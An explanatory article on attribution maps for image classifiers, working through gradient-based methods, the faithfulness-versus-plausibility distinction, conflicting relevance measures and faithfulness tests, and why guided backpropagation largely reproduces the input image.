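# Decision relevance and visual plausibility as tests of attribution maps

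## Attribution maps and two ways of judging them

An attribution map gives each feature of an input a score meant to show how much that feature mattered to one output of a neural network. In image classification, the features are usually pixels, and software displays the scores as a coloured overlay or as a grey picture in which bright areas mark important pixels. Attribution maps are also called saliency maps or heatmaps. An attribution method is a procedure that computes the map from a network, an input and a chosen output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the task as dividing the credit or blame for a single prediction among the input's features.

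With an attribution map, a doctor could see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis, and a developer could find out that a network depends on something it should not. Both uses require the map to be accurate about the network, but a map can look right even when it is inaccurate.

### From pixels to a class score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel in a grey image and three (red, green and blue) in a colour one. A classifier processes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the outputs mostly match the labels. In a convolutional network, the usual kind in this literature, many layers apply the same small set of weights at every position, so their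 output is also a grid, called a feature map.

The network applies a non-linear function between the sums, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU(z) = max(0, z) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called the logit. The softmax formula then turns the logits S into probabilities: P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), where the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for horse, cow and dog give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the cow logit drops from 1 to 0, the probability of horse rises to 0.79 although the horse logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits to generate images typical of a class, since a class's probability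 can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. Attribution methods usually explain the logit too.

### The gradient, on two pixels

The gradient of a score is a list of rates, one per input, each giving how fast the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay put. Take a classifier with only two pixels and no ReLU, whose logit for some class is

S = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂.

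The gradient is (2, 0.5) for every image. If the first pixel is nearly black (x₁ = 0.1) and the second is bright (x₂ = 0.8), the score is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The gradient ranks the first pixel higher because a small change there moves the score four times as much, but the second pixel supplied two thirds of the score. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, call these two quantities responsiveness and contribution. In their example, a gradient indicates how to make an image more of a cat, which differs from what makes it a cat. So even in a model this simple, either pixel can defensibly be called the one that mattered, depending on how relevance is defined.

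A ReLU adds a further complication, because its gradient is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a map based on it would give the input no importance, even though changing x from 2 to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

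### The common methods

The plain gradient is the oldest of the relevant methods. Near a given image, a deep network's logit is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values, even though the network as a whole is not linear, and the gradient gives the weights. Simonyan and colleagues computed it with one pass of backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation from output to input that is also used in training. To make a map, they took the gradient's absolute value at each pixel, using the largest of the three channel values for colour images. These maps tend to be speckled.

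Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which gives the contributions (0.2, 0.4) in the two-pixel model. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that where zero encodes black, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, so if a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will not highlight the ball.

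Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat region by not relying on the gradient at a single point. It starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for absence and is often a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual image x, collecting gradients on the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

For the one-input network, with baseline 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the input receives a score of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The individual scores depend on the choice of baseline. In the two-pixel model, a black baseline gives (0.2, 0.4), the same as gradient times input. For the same network and image, a mid-grey baseline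 of 0.5 gives (−0.8, 0.15), so the dark pixel now counts heavily against the class.

SmoothGrad addresses the speckle by adding random noise to many copies of the image, computing a map for each copy and averaging the maps. Smilkov and colleagues had observed that the gradient at a pixel can change sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart. They judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and found that using more than 50 copies changed little. The averaging works with any gradient-based method. It would not change the plain gradient of the two-pixel model, because that gradient is the same for every input.

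*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes an attribution map from the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer. It gives each feature map a weight α_k, which is the gradient of the class logit with respect to that feature map, averaged over all positions. The attribution map is ReLU(Σ α_k A^k), where the ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. For the networks mostly used in the paper, the map measures 14 by 14 cells and is then enlarged to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM therefore produces soft blobs over regions, whereas the pixel-level methods produce dots and lines.

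Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, alters the backward pass itself and produces unusually clean pictures.

These methods can disagree. In a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, cited by Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ordered the features identically. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, since each depends on a choice of baseline, path or neighbourhood. A user with two different maps of one prediction needs a way to judge them.

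### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two standards that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They took the terms from earlier work but made the separation a rule for evaluation. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies to images without much trouble. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, define faithfulness as the extent to which the pixels that a map ranks as important are important to the network. They define plausibility as whether the map makes sense to a human observer. Some researchers score plausibility by counting how many of the top pixels fall inside an outline that a person drew around the object.

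Either property can occur without the other, and Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of each case. A printout of all the network's weights would be a perfectly faithful account of it but would convince nobody. If someone asked people which features they would use themselves and gave their answer back as the explanation, they would find it entirely plausible, even though the network had played no part in it.

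Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful viewer cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because a person who already understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. People who rate maps by eye are judging plausibility. Less obviously, comparing maps with human annotations of the correct evidence also measures plausibility, since the annotations record what the network ought to have used. Yet appearance was for some time a normal standard. Smilkov and colleagues, who noted that they had no ground truth to measure against, followed earlier papers in checking for "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights should fall on the object and not on the background.

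The definition of faithfulness also has problems. A map reduces millions of operations to one number per pixel, so it will always lose something, and Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness to be a matter of degree, high enough or too low for a given use. It is also unclear what a network's "reasoning process" consists of. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) went on to call the requirement vague and incomplete. Their example is a text classifier in two parts, where the first part selects some words and the second receives only those words. By the accepted standard, the selection is faithful by construction. But the first part could encode the answer in the pattern of the selection, for example by picking words near the start for one class and near the end for another. When they trained a separate model on the pattern alone,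 without the text, it predicted one such classifier's outputs on film reviews 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. This does not prove that the classifier used the pattern, but it does show that a reader can know which words were selected and still misunderstand why.

### One photograph, four cases

Suppose a photograph shows a horse in a field, with a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner, and a network correctly classifies it as a horse. The network may have relied on the animal, or it may have relied on the watermark because that mark appeared mostly on pictures of horses in its training data. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found this kind of reliance on a source tag in horse photographs, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The attribution map may also mark either the horse or the watermark, so there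 are four possible cases.

| | The map marks the horse | The map marks the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| **The network relied on the horse** | faithful and plausible | unfaithful and implausible |
| **The network relied on the watermark** | unfaithful but plausible | faithful but implausible |

A real network can use both the animal and the mark, but the simplified table still shows the problem. A person looking at a map sees only the column, which is enough to judge plausibility but not faithfulness, because faithfulness also depends on the row.

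A viewer who dislikes the map with the bright watermark cannot tell from the picture whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. The developer should fix the training data if the network has learned a bad shortcut and the map correctly shows it, but discard the map if the network is sound and the method is wrong. When Sundararajan and colleagues looked for a way to evaluate methods by experiment, they could not separate errors caused by the model from errors caused by the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead. The speckle in plain gradient maps poses a milder form of the same problem. The scattered pixels may really be central to the network's output, or the scatter may be an artefact of using the gradient, and Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could tell in advance which it was.

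A viewer who sees the map with the bright horse has no such puzzle, but is arguably worse off. In this case, the lower left cell of the table, the network and the method are both at fault, and together they produce the picture the viewer hoped for. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the actual basis for the prediction. In the horse example, the developer would release a classifier that fails when the watermark is missing.

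Even a simple failure can put a horse into the map, because the horse is already in the photograph. For example, Smilkov and colleagues point out that when a method multiplies its scores by the pixel values, an edge between black and white in the image can appear as an edge in the map even if the scores had none. A procedure that only traced the outlines in a picture would draw a recognisable animal whichever row of the table the network belonged to, so the viewer would learn nothing from it about the network's decision. A sensible-looking map is evidence of faithfulness only if its appearance carries information about the row.

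## What it can mean for a feature to be relevant to a decision

Whether the map of the horse photograph was faithful depended on whether the network relied on the animal or the watermark. But "relied on" has several precise meanings, and the same features can rank differently under each. Anyone who says that a map shows what the network used therefore needs to specify which meaning they intend.

### Four measures on one small model

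Suppose three numbers describe the photograph. The evidence from the horse's head has strength x₁, the evidence from its body has strength x₂, and the watermark has strength x₃. A small network computes the horse score as

f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2x₃.

Only the stronger of the head and the body counts, so either can substitute for the other. An ordinary ReLU network can compute this maximum exactly, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The photograph is x = (1, 0.9, 1), which scores 1.2, and the baseline is 0. We define f(S) as the score when the features in S keep their values and all others take the baseline value.

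*Local sensitivity* is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ. A slight change in the head changes the score by the same amount, while a slight change in the body has no effect because the head is stronger. But a zero gradient is weak evidence of irrelevance. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish among features whose derivative is zero at one point, features that have no effect anywhere near that point, and features that have no effect on any input. The body has no effect near this photograph, but it would determine the score if something hid the head.

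*Necessity* is the drop in score when the features in S are removed: f(x) − f(everything except S). Researchers who evaluate text classifiers call it comprehensiveness. Without the head, the score is still 1.1 because of the body, so the drop is only 0.1.

*Sufficiency* measures the score f(S) that the features produce on their own, or equivalently how far f(S) falls below the full score. The body alone scores 0.9.

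The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, gives each feature a share of the total. For n features it is

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. In other words, add the features one at a time, note how much the score rises when feature i arrives, and average over every possible order. In half of the orders the head arrives before the body and adds 1, and in the other half it arrives later and adds 0.1, so its share is 0.55. The shares always add up to the difference between the full score and the baseline score, here 1.2.

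| | Head (x₁) | Body (x₂) | Watermark (x₃) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | head, watermark, body |
| **Drop on removal** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | watermark, head, body |
| **Score alone** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | head, body, watermark |
| **Shapley value** | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.2 | head, body, watermark |

All of these numbers are correct. Removing the watermark lowers the score more than removing any other feature, although the watermark supplies only a sixth of the score, because nothing else in the picture can replace it. A developer who wants to know how the classifier would perform on photographs without a watermark needs that drop in score. The developer would use the score from the watermark alone to check whether the classifier might mistake an empty field with a watermark for a horse.

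Requiring the scores to add up does not help either. Integrated gradients also distributes 1.2, but as (1, 0, 0.2), because the head's value exceeds the body's along the whole straight path from black. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, since it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

Maps normally mark many pixels at once, and the same conflict arises for sets of pixels. The head and the watermark together give the full score of 1.2, but removing both still leaves a score of 0.9. The head and the body give only 1.0, but removing them lowers the score to 0.2. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity with a tolerance ε. A set is ε-sufficient if it alone scores within ε of the full score, and ε-necessary if removing it brings the score within ε of the baseline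 score. The second condition is demanding, since not every drop in score meets it. With ε = 0.2, the head and the body together meet both conditions, while the head and the watermark are sufficient but far from necessary. The paper proposes searching for a small set that minimises a weighted sum of the two gaps, but the user must choose the weight.

A feature can also affect the output and still get an attribution score of zero. Suppose a network responds to the difference between two patches, f = |x₁ − x₂|, and both equal 1 in a given image. Blacking out either patch raises the output from 0 to 1. But both Shapley values are zero, because each patch raises the output by 1 when it is added first and lowers it by 1 when it is added second. Raskutti and colleagues point out that although a feature with no effect always gets a Shapley value of zero, a value of zero doesn't show that a feature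 has no effect. Integrated gradients can also give such a feature a score of zero, because positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel. Raskutti and colleagues do not say that such cancellation is common in practice.

### From a score to a decision

The measures so far apply to a score, but a decision also needs a rule that turns the score into an answer. Suppose the small network answers "horse" whenever the score exceeds 0.5. Then removing any one feature does not change the answer, and either the head or the body is enough to produce it. If the threshold is 1.05 instead, removing the watermark changes the answer to "not a horse", while removing only the head or only the body does not. The watermark is now the only individually necessary feature, although the function f has not changed.

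Some definitions of relevance are based directly on the classifier's decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures the necessity of a feature's value by varying that feature alone and checking whether the classifier's output can change. It measures sufficiency by holding the feature fixed and varying everything else. A method that explains a score can miss what these checks find, and vice versa.

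A classifier with many classes picks the class with the highest logit, so a feature that adds the same large amount to every logit has no effect on the decision. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, built such a case from a linear classifier of handwritten digits, in which every pixel's contribution is known. They changed the weights of the top left corner pixel so that it added the same amount to every digit's logit, and more than any other pixel did. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent, but the share of images whose top-ranked pixel lay inside a box around the digit fell from 100 per cent to zero. Wang and Wang use the result to argue against such localization scores, since a map that marks the corner shows the contributions correctly. But the corner would not help a user understand why the answer was 7 and not 1,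 because it adds the same amount to both logits.

In a less contrived example, the logits for horse, cow and dog are 2, 1 and 0, and a patch of grass contributes 1 to horse and 1 to cow. Without the grass, the logits are 1, 0 and 0. The probability of horse drops from 0.67 to 0.58 and that of dog rises from 0.09 to 0.21, but horse remains 2.7 times as probable as cow. The grass is therefore relevant to "horse rather than dog" but not to "horse rather than cow". A map of the horse logit alone shows the grass whichever comparison is meant. Jacovi and Goldberg, drawing on research into how people explain things to each other, argue that someone who asks "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?" and often leaves Q unsaid. They therefore want an explanation of a classifier to specify the class that lost. An attribution map can do this by explaining the difference between two logits.

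### Relevant to the network or to the task

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) discusses probabilistic versions of two old philosophical concepts, necessity and sufficiency. The sufficiency of x for y is P(y | x), and its necessity is P(x | y). If a network answers "horse" on every photograph with a watermark, but only a fifth of its "horse" answers come from such photographs, the watermark's sufficiency for that answer is 1 and its necessity is 0.2. These numbers measure only how often the watermark and the answer occur together, so they would be the same if the network ignored the watermark and recognised the animals.

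The same problem arises with the Shapley value, because someone has to define f(S) when some features are absent. One rule replaces the absent features with baseline values, as in the small model, or with values from other images. Another averages the score over images that share the known features, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Under the second rule, a watermark that the network ignores can still receive credit, because its presence makes a horse more likely and so raises the expected score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether that is a merit or a paradox. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither rule is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

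Replacing the values seems better for judging faithfulness, because it assigns no relevance to a feature that cannot change the output. However, it produces mixtures of kept and replaced features that may never have appeared in the network's training data, and the network's behaviour on them may be weak evidence of how it behaves on photographs.

A network can also use a feature that carries no information about the task. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-feature example that translates easily into pixels. Let y be the quantity the network should report. An object patch has brightness x₁ = y − x₂, where x₂ is a shading effect unrelated to y, and a background patch shows x₂ on its own. The best linear model adds the two brightnesses, since x₁ + x₂ = y. The background patch therefore has the same weight as the object patch, even though it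 has no statistical association with y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to cancel noise in other features. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather could act as suppressors in photographs.

According to Haufe and colleagues, gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and several other methods all give suppressors non-zero scores, and these methods score well on removal tests for doing so, since blacking out the background patch makes the prediction worse. They regard this as a failure because a user who sees the background highlighted will conclude that it is informative about the class. They want a non-zero score to imply a statistical association with the target. They also question whether the model "uses" the patch, because if the shading in the scene changed, both patches would change together and the output would stay the same.

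The warning about the user's conclusion is sound. In a hiring model, for example, a large score on a protected attribute could mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it subtracts the attribute's influence from other features. But the objection concerns what people can learn about the task from the map. If the question is what this network computes from these pixels, the background patch belongs in the map, and omitting it would hide part of the calculation. A map can therefore look wrong to a viewer even when it is faithful and the network is sound, unlike the map with the bright watermark, which pointed to a fault in either the network or the attribution method.

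The opposite mismatch occurs when features duplicate each other. Raskutti and colleagues consider f = ½x₁ + ½x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. Once one feature is known, the other adds nothing to the task, but this function depends on both.

### Tests that reverse each other's rankings

Since there are several senses of relevance, there are several tests of faithfulness, and they can disagree about the same map. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, made this precise. They call two tests rank-non-equivalent if there is some model, input and pair of explanations for which one test puts the first explanation ahead and the other test puts the second ahead. They show that this holds for every pairing of three well-known tests. Two are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, applied to the top features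 of a map. The third is infidelity, which treats the attribution scores φ as predictions. If a perturbation I changes the input from x to x − I, the scores should predict the resulting drop:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²].

The proof uses four on-off features, all on, with a total score of 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation that lists those numbers has an infidelity of zero, the best possible, but its top two features score only 1 on their own. A second explanation, which ranks features 2 and 3 highest, does better on sufficiency because those two score 7. A third ranks features 3 and 4 highest, and removing them lowers the score by 19, compared with 14 and 15 for the top two features of the first and second explanations. Each explanation therefore does best on one of the three tests. The model is also well behaved, in that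 switching a feature on never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues then rewrite eight published tests in a common form with three parts. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The *assessment* is a rule for what counts as a favourable response to each alteration. The *aggregation* combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. For comprehensiveness, the only comparison is the input without the marked features, and the assessment is the drop in the model's score. The area over the perturbation curve keeps that assessment but uses a series of comparisons, with more and more of the top-ranked regions replaced. The insertion score restores features instead, and a high model score counts as favourable.

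The eight tests fall into three groups. Some check whether attribution scores predict or track changes in output, some whether disturbing the marked features changes the model's score, and some whether keeping the marked features maintains that score or disturbing the unmarked ones leaves it unchanged. This turns the vague question "is the map faithful?" into a list of choices that a tester can write down and defend. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly defines faithfulness relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance, but it also requires the model's training to have covered the altered inputs, which the three-part form does not.

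### One unfinished requirement or several different ones

Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for why faithfulness tests disagree. Researchers may hold rival ideas of faithfulness, share one idea that leaves choices open, or measure one agreed quantity with different errors. They defend the second, that faithfulness is a single, incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation. They argue that measurement error cannot be the reason, because the tests define different quantities and would disagree even if everyone computed them perfectly. They also reject rival ideas as the reason, because every test checks a claim about the model against the model's own scores, although the claim varies between tests. For example, a highlighted region could mean that the output depends on those pixels or that those pixels would be enough to produce it, and the map does not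 show which is meant.

Raskutti and colleagues describe notions of relevance as "different scientific questions rather than competing estimates of a single underlying quantity", and say researchers should not benchmark methods against each other unless the methods target the same notion. Wang and Wang give the example of a linear model, where one map may show the weights and another the weights times the inputs. A test that sets pixels to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, will favour the second map because it shows exactly how much each removal subtracts from the model's output. The first map scores worse even though it describes the model's sensitivity without error.

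In practice the two readings largely agree. On either reading, the tests are not noisy measures of one thing, so it would be a mistake to average a map's scores on several tests and call the result its faithfulness. Only the single-relation reading explains why a removal test, which checks the map against the network's output, counts as a test of faithfulness while a comparison with human outlines does not.

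But some of the unity comes from limits on which tests qualify. A test fits the three-part form only if it judges the model through its scores on the original and altered inputs. The paper acknowledges that this excludes tests that retrain the model. It also excludes any standard that looks at internal computation. For example, a network can compute the small model's output, max(x₁, x₂), as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where the body's signal passes straight to the output and the head adds a correction. It can also compute it as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where the head's signal passes straight through and, for this photograph, the unit that compares the body with the head is off. The two networks give identical scores on every input, so no test of this form can distinguish them. Someone who thinks a faithful map should follow the model's "reasoning process" could reasonably want different maps for them.

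Shanklin and colleagues themselves say that such a dispute would be about the standard of accuracy, which makes it a case of rival ideas. Their claim is convincing for tests of input-output behaviour, and they limit it to feature attributions and selected features. It does not show that everything researchers call faithfulness is one relation.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues settle any choices the general requirement leaves open by looking at the setting in which people use the explanation. Their case study is the adverse action notice, in which a US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure groups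 related inputs into factors, takes the profile of an approved applicant as the baseline, divides the difference in risk score among the factors, and reports those with the largest shares.

The setting favours a baseline close to the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The bank's procedure allows that choice, although its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

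Joint effects are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither does so alone, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the recorded figure for credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

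Ranking the factors by removing each one individually does not always solve the problem. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies when *either* factor is bad. Then correcting one of two bad factors leaves the penalty in place, so removal gives both factors zero, much as it gave the head and the body almost nothing in the horse model. The Shapley values are again 2 and 2, so an applicant who wants to know whether fixing one factor would be enough to escape the penalty can't tell from them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting provides good reasons for the baseline but does not settle how to treat joint effects.

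A loan notice's legal purpose and the regulator's examples help justify the choice of baseline. Heatmaps in papers on image classification often have neither, so the choice of black or blur as the baseline has no comparable support.

### What people take an explanation to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier proposed that the requirement should also cover how readers interpret an explanation. People who see an explanation of behaviour take in a causal chain, the steps that led to the result, and also attribute an intention to whoever or whatever took those steps. An explanation can describe the steps correctly and still mislead if readers attribute the wrong purpose to them. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation's faithfulness *aligned* when the causal chain behaves as readers expect.

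Their main case is again the two-part text classifier. In an invented film review, the first part classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", which happened to accompany negative reviews in training, but passes on only the word "disappointed". The second part then outputs "negative". The highlight is faithful by the usual standard, since the second part received only "disappointed", but a reader will naturally and wrongly think that the disappointment caused the verdict.

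Jacovi and Goldberg deny that this brings plausibility back in. They say that whoever gives an explanation may want to persuade, but the person receiving it wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. A highlight has to express the *kind* of claim the reader expects, but the content of that claim may be as surprising as the model's behaviour. A highlight on "Iran", for example, would have been alarming but still aligned.

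Their remedy reverses the order of the steps. The model first decides on the full text, a selector then picks some words, and the system checks that the model gives the same answer on those words alone. Readers may then take the highlighted words as evidence that supports the decision, but not as a complete account of what the model considered, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not offer them as one. The check guarantees sufficiency but does not test necessity. With the threshold at 0.5, the horse's body alone scores 0.9 and would pass, although removing the body from the photograph changes neither the answer nor the score.

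## Clear maps that ignore the decision: guided backpropagation and image recovery

Guided backpropagation does little more than trace the outlines in a picture. Its clean maps barely change when the user asks about a different class. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, attributed this to one small modification of the backward pass, whose effect is easy to calculate by hand for a simple network.

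### Three backward rules for a ReLU

When backpropagation, working down from the logit, reaches a ReLU, it already has a number R, the rate at which the logit changes with the ReLU's output. It now needs the corresponding rate for the ReLU's input, y. Three methods differ only in what they pass down at this point:

- The plain gradient passes R if y > 0 and zero otherwise, because a ReLU is flat when its input is negative.
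- DeconvNet, a visualisation method by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, passes R if R > 0 and zero otherwise, whatever y is.
- Guided backpropagation passes R only if y and R are both positive.

| Input y | Signal R | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An active unit that counts against the class (y = 2, R = −3) sends −3 down under the plain gradient and nothing under DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. *Striving for Simplicity* deleted such signals because it aimed to show which patterns in an image excite a unit high up in the network, and negative signals come from units that reduce that excitation. The paper acknowledged that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. That matters little for showing what excites a unit, but it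 matters for explaining a class decision, which depends on the evidence against each class as well as for it.

### How a random network can draw a photograph

Nie and colleagues asked what these rules produce in an untrained network. Their network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a final layer of class weights. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies to one image patch at a time. For a patch y, filter i computes ReLU(wᵢ·y), where wᵢ·y is the sum of the filter weights, each multiplied by the matching pixel. The class weight Vᵢ determines how much that output adds to the logit. All the weights are drawn randomly from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

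The chain rule gives each patch's contribution to the map, apart from a scaling factor. Both sums run over the active filters, those with wᵢ·y > 0:

plain gradient: Σ Vᵢ wᵢ

guided backpropagation: Σ max(Vᵢ, 0) wᵢ

Suppose the patch is y = (0.6, 0.8) and the weights have a variance of 1. The filters (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4) are equally likely. Each gives wᵢ·y = 1, so both are active, and their average is the patch itself, (0.6, 0.8). Averaging the contributions of all filters also gives a multiple of the patch. Each filter splits into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The right-angled part doesn't affect whether the filter is active and is as often positive as negative, so it averages to zero. The part along the patch is positive for every active filter. With inactive filters counted as zero, it averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, over all filters. The average active-filter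 contribution is therefore 0.40 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32), and nothing in the calculation so far depends on the class.

The plain gradient multiplies each filter by a class weight that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average contribution drops to zero. Guided backpropagation replaces the negative class weights with zero. The resulting weights have a positive mean, again about 0.40, so the average contribution per filter is 0.16 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.095, 0.127). With 1,000 filters, the guided sum is roughly (95, 127), give or take about 15 in each number, while the plain gradient's sum is zero, give or take about 22. A different class has different weights Vᵢ, but their positive parts have the same mean, so its guided sum is also near (95, 127).

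Adding up the patches in their proper places recovers a version of the photograph. The plain gradient gives noise, which is correct here because the network's sensitivity to each pixel is random.

Nie and colleagues estimate that for patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, thousands of filters keep the error in the averaging below 0.1, and that the number required grows in proportion to the number of values in a patch. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes in the whole image, which is about 150,000 values for a standard photograph, so guided backpropagation on a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 hidden units, the picture was worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters. The maps are therefore clear partly because of the network's architecture and partly because of the backward rule, neither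 of which depends on what the network has learned.

Unlike guided backpropagation, DeconvNet produces noise in this simple network. It deletes the negative class weights but sums over all the filters, including inactive ones, and random filters average to zero. To recover the image, it needs max-pooling, a common layer that keeps only the largest output in each small neighbourhood and sends the backward signal only to that position. The largest output usually comes from an active filter, so pooling restores most of the missing condition on y. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat. This also explains why, in *Striving for Simplicity*, DeconvNet failed on a network without pooling.

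### What the approximation loses

The paper's theorem says that the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image. Leon Sixt found an error in the original proof, and the corrected version gives the average contribution of a patch as

c²/(2π) × y/‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the patch's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Dividing by the length discards the patch's strength. The faint patch (0.06, 0.08) contributes the same (0.095, 0.127) as a patch ten times as strong. To get from this formula to the image itself, one has to assume that all patches have about the same length, and in a photograph with both deep shadow and bright fur they do not.

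So the method returns something closer to a copy of the image with its contrast evened out. It multiplies each pixel by a positive factor, which is larger where the surrounding patches are weak. This preserves shapes and textures, which are enough for a viewer to recognise the animal. The scaling makes the copy less exact but no more informative about the decision, because the factor depends on the image and not on the class.

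### From random weights to trained ones

For deeper random networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signals arriving at the first layer are still approximately independent random numbers with mean zero, so the calculation still applies. They tested this on VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 layers of weights. When all its weights were random, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the plain gradient produced noise.

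After training, the filters no longer point in all directions. Many filters in the first layer respond to edges, so a patch of plain wall may activate none of them and drop out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patterns. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result *partial* image recovery. The map resembles the output of an edge detector, except that some of the background is missing.

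This filtering makes the maps more persuasive, because a viewer who sees a cat on a clean background will tend to think that the network has identified the cat. The map does carry some information about the trained network, since random weights would have kept the background. But that information concerns the patterns that pass through the convolutional filters, which are the same whichever class the user asks about. In the horse photograph, if the filters respond to the edges of both the animal and the lettering, both will appear in the map, regardless of which one the classification depended on.

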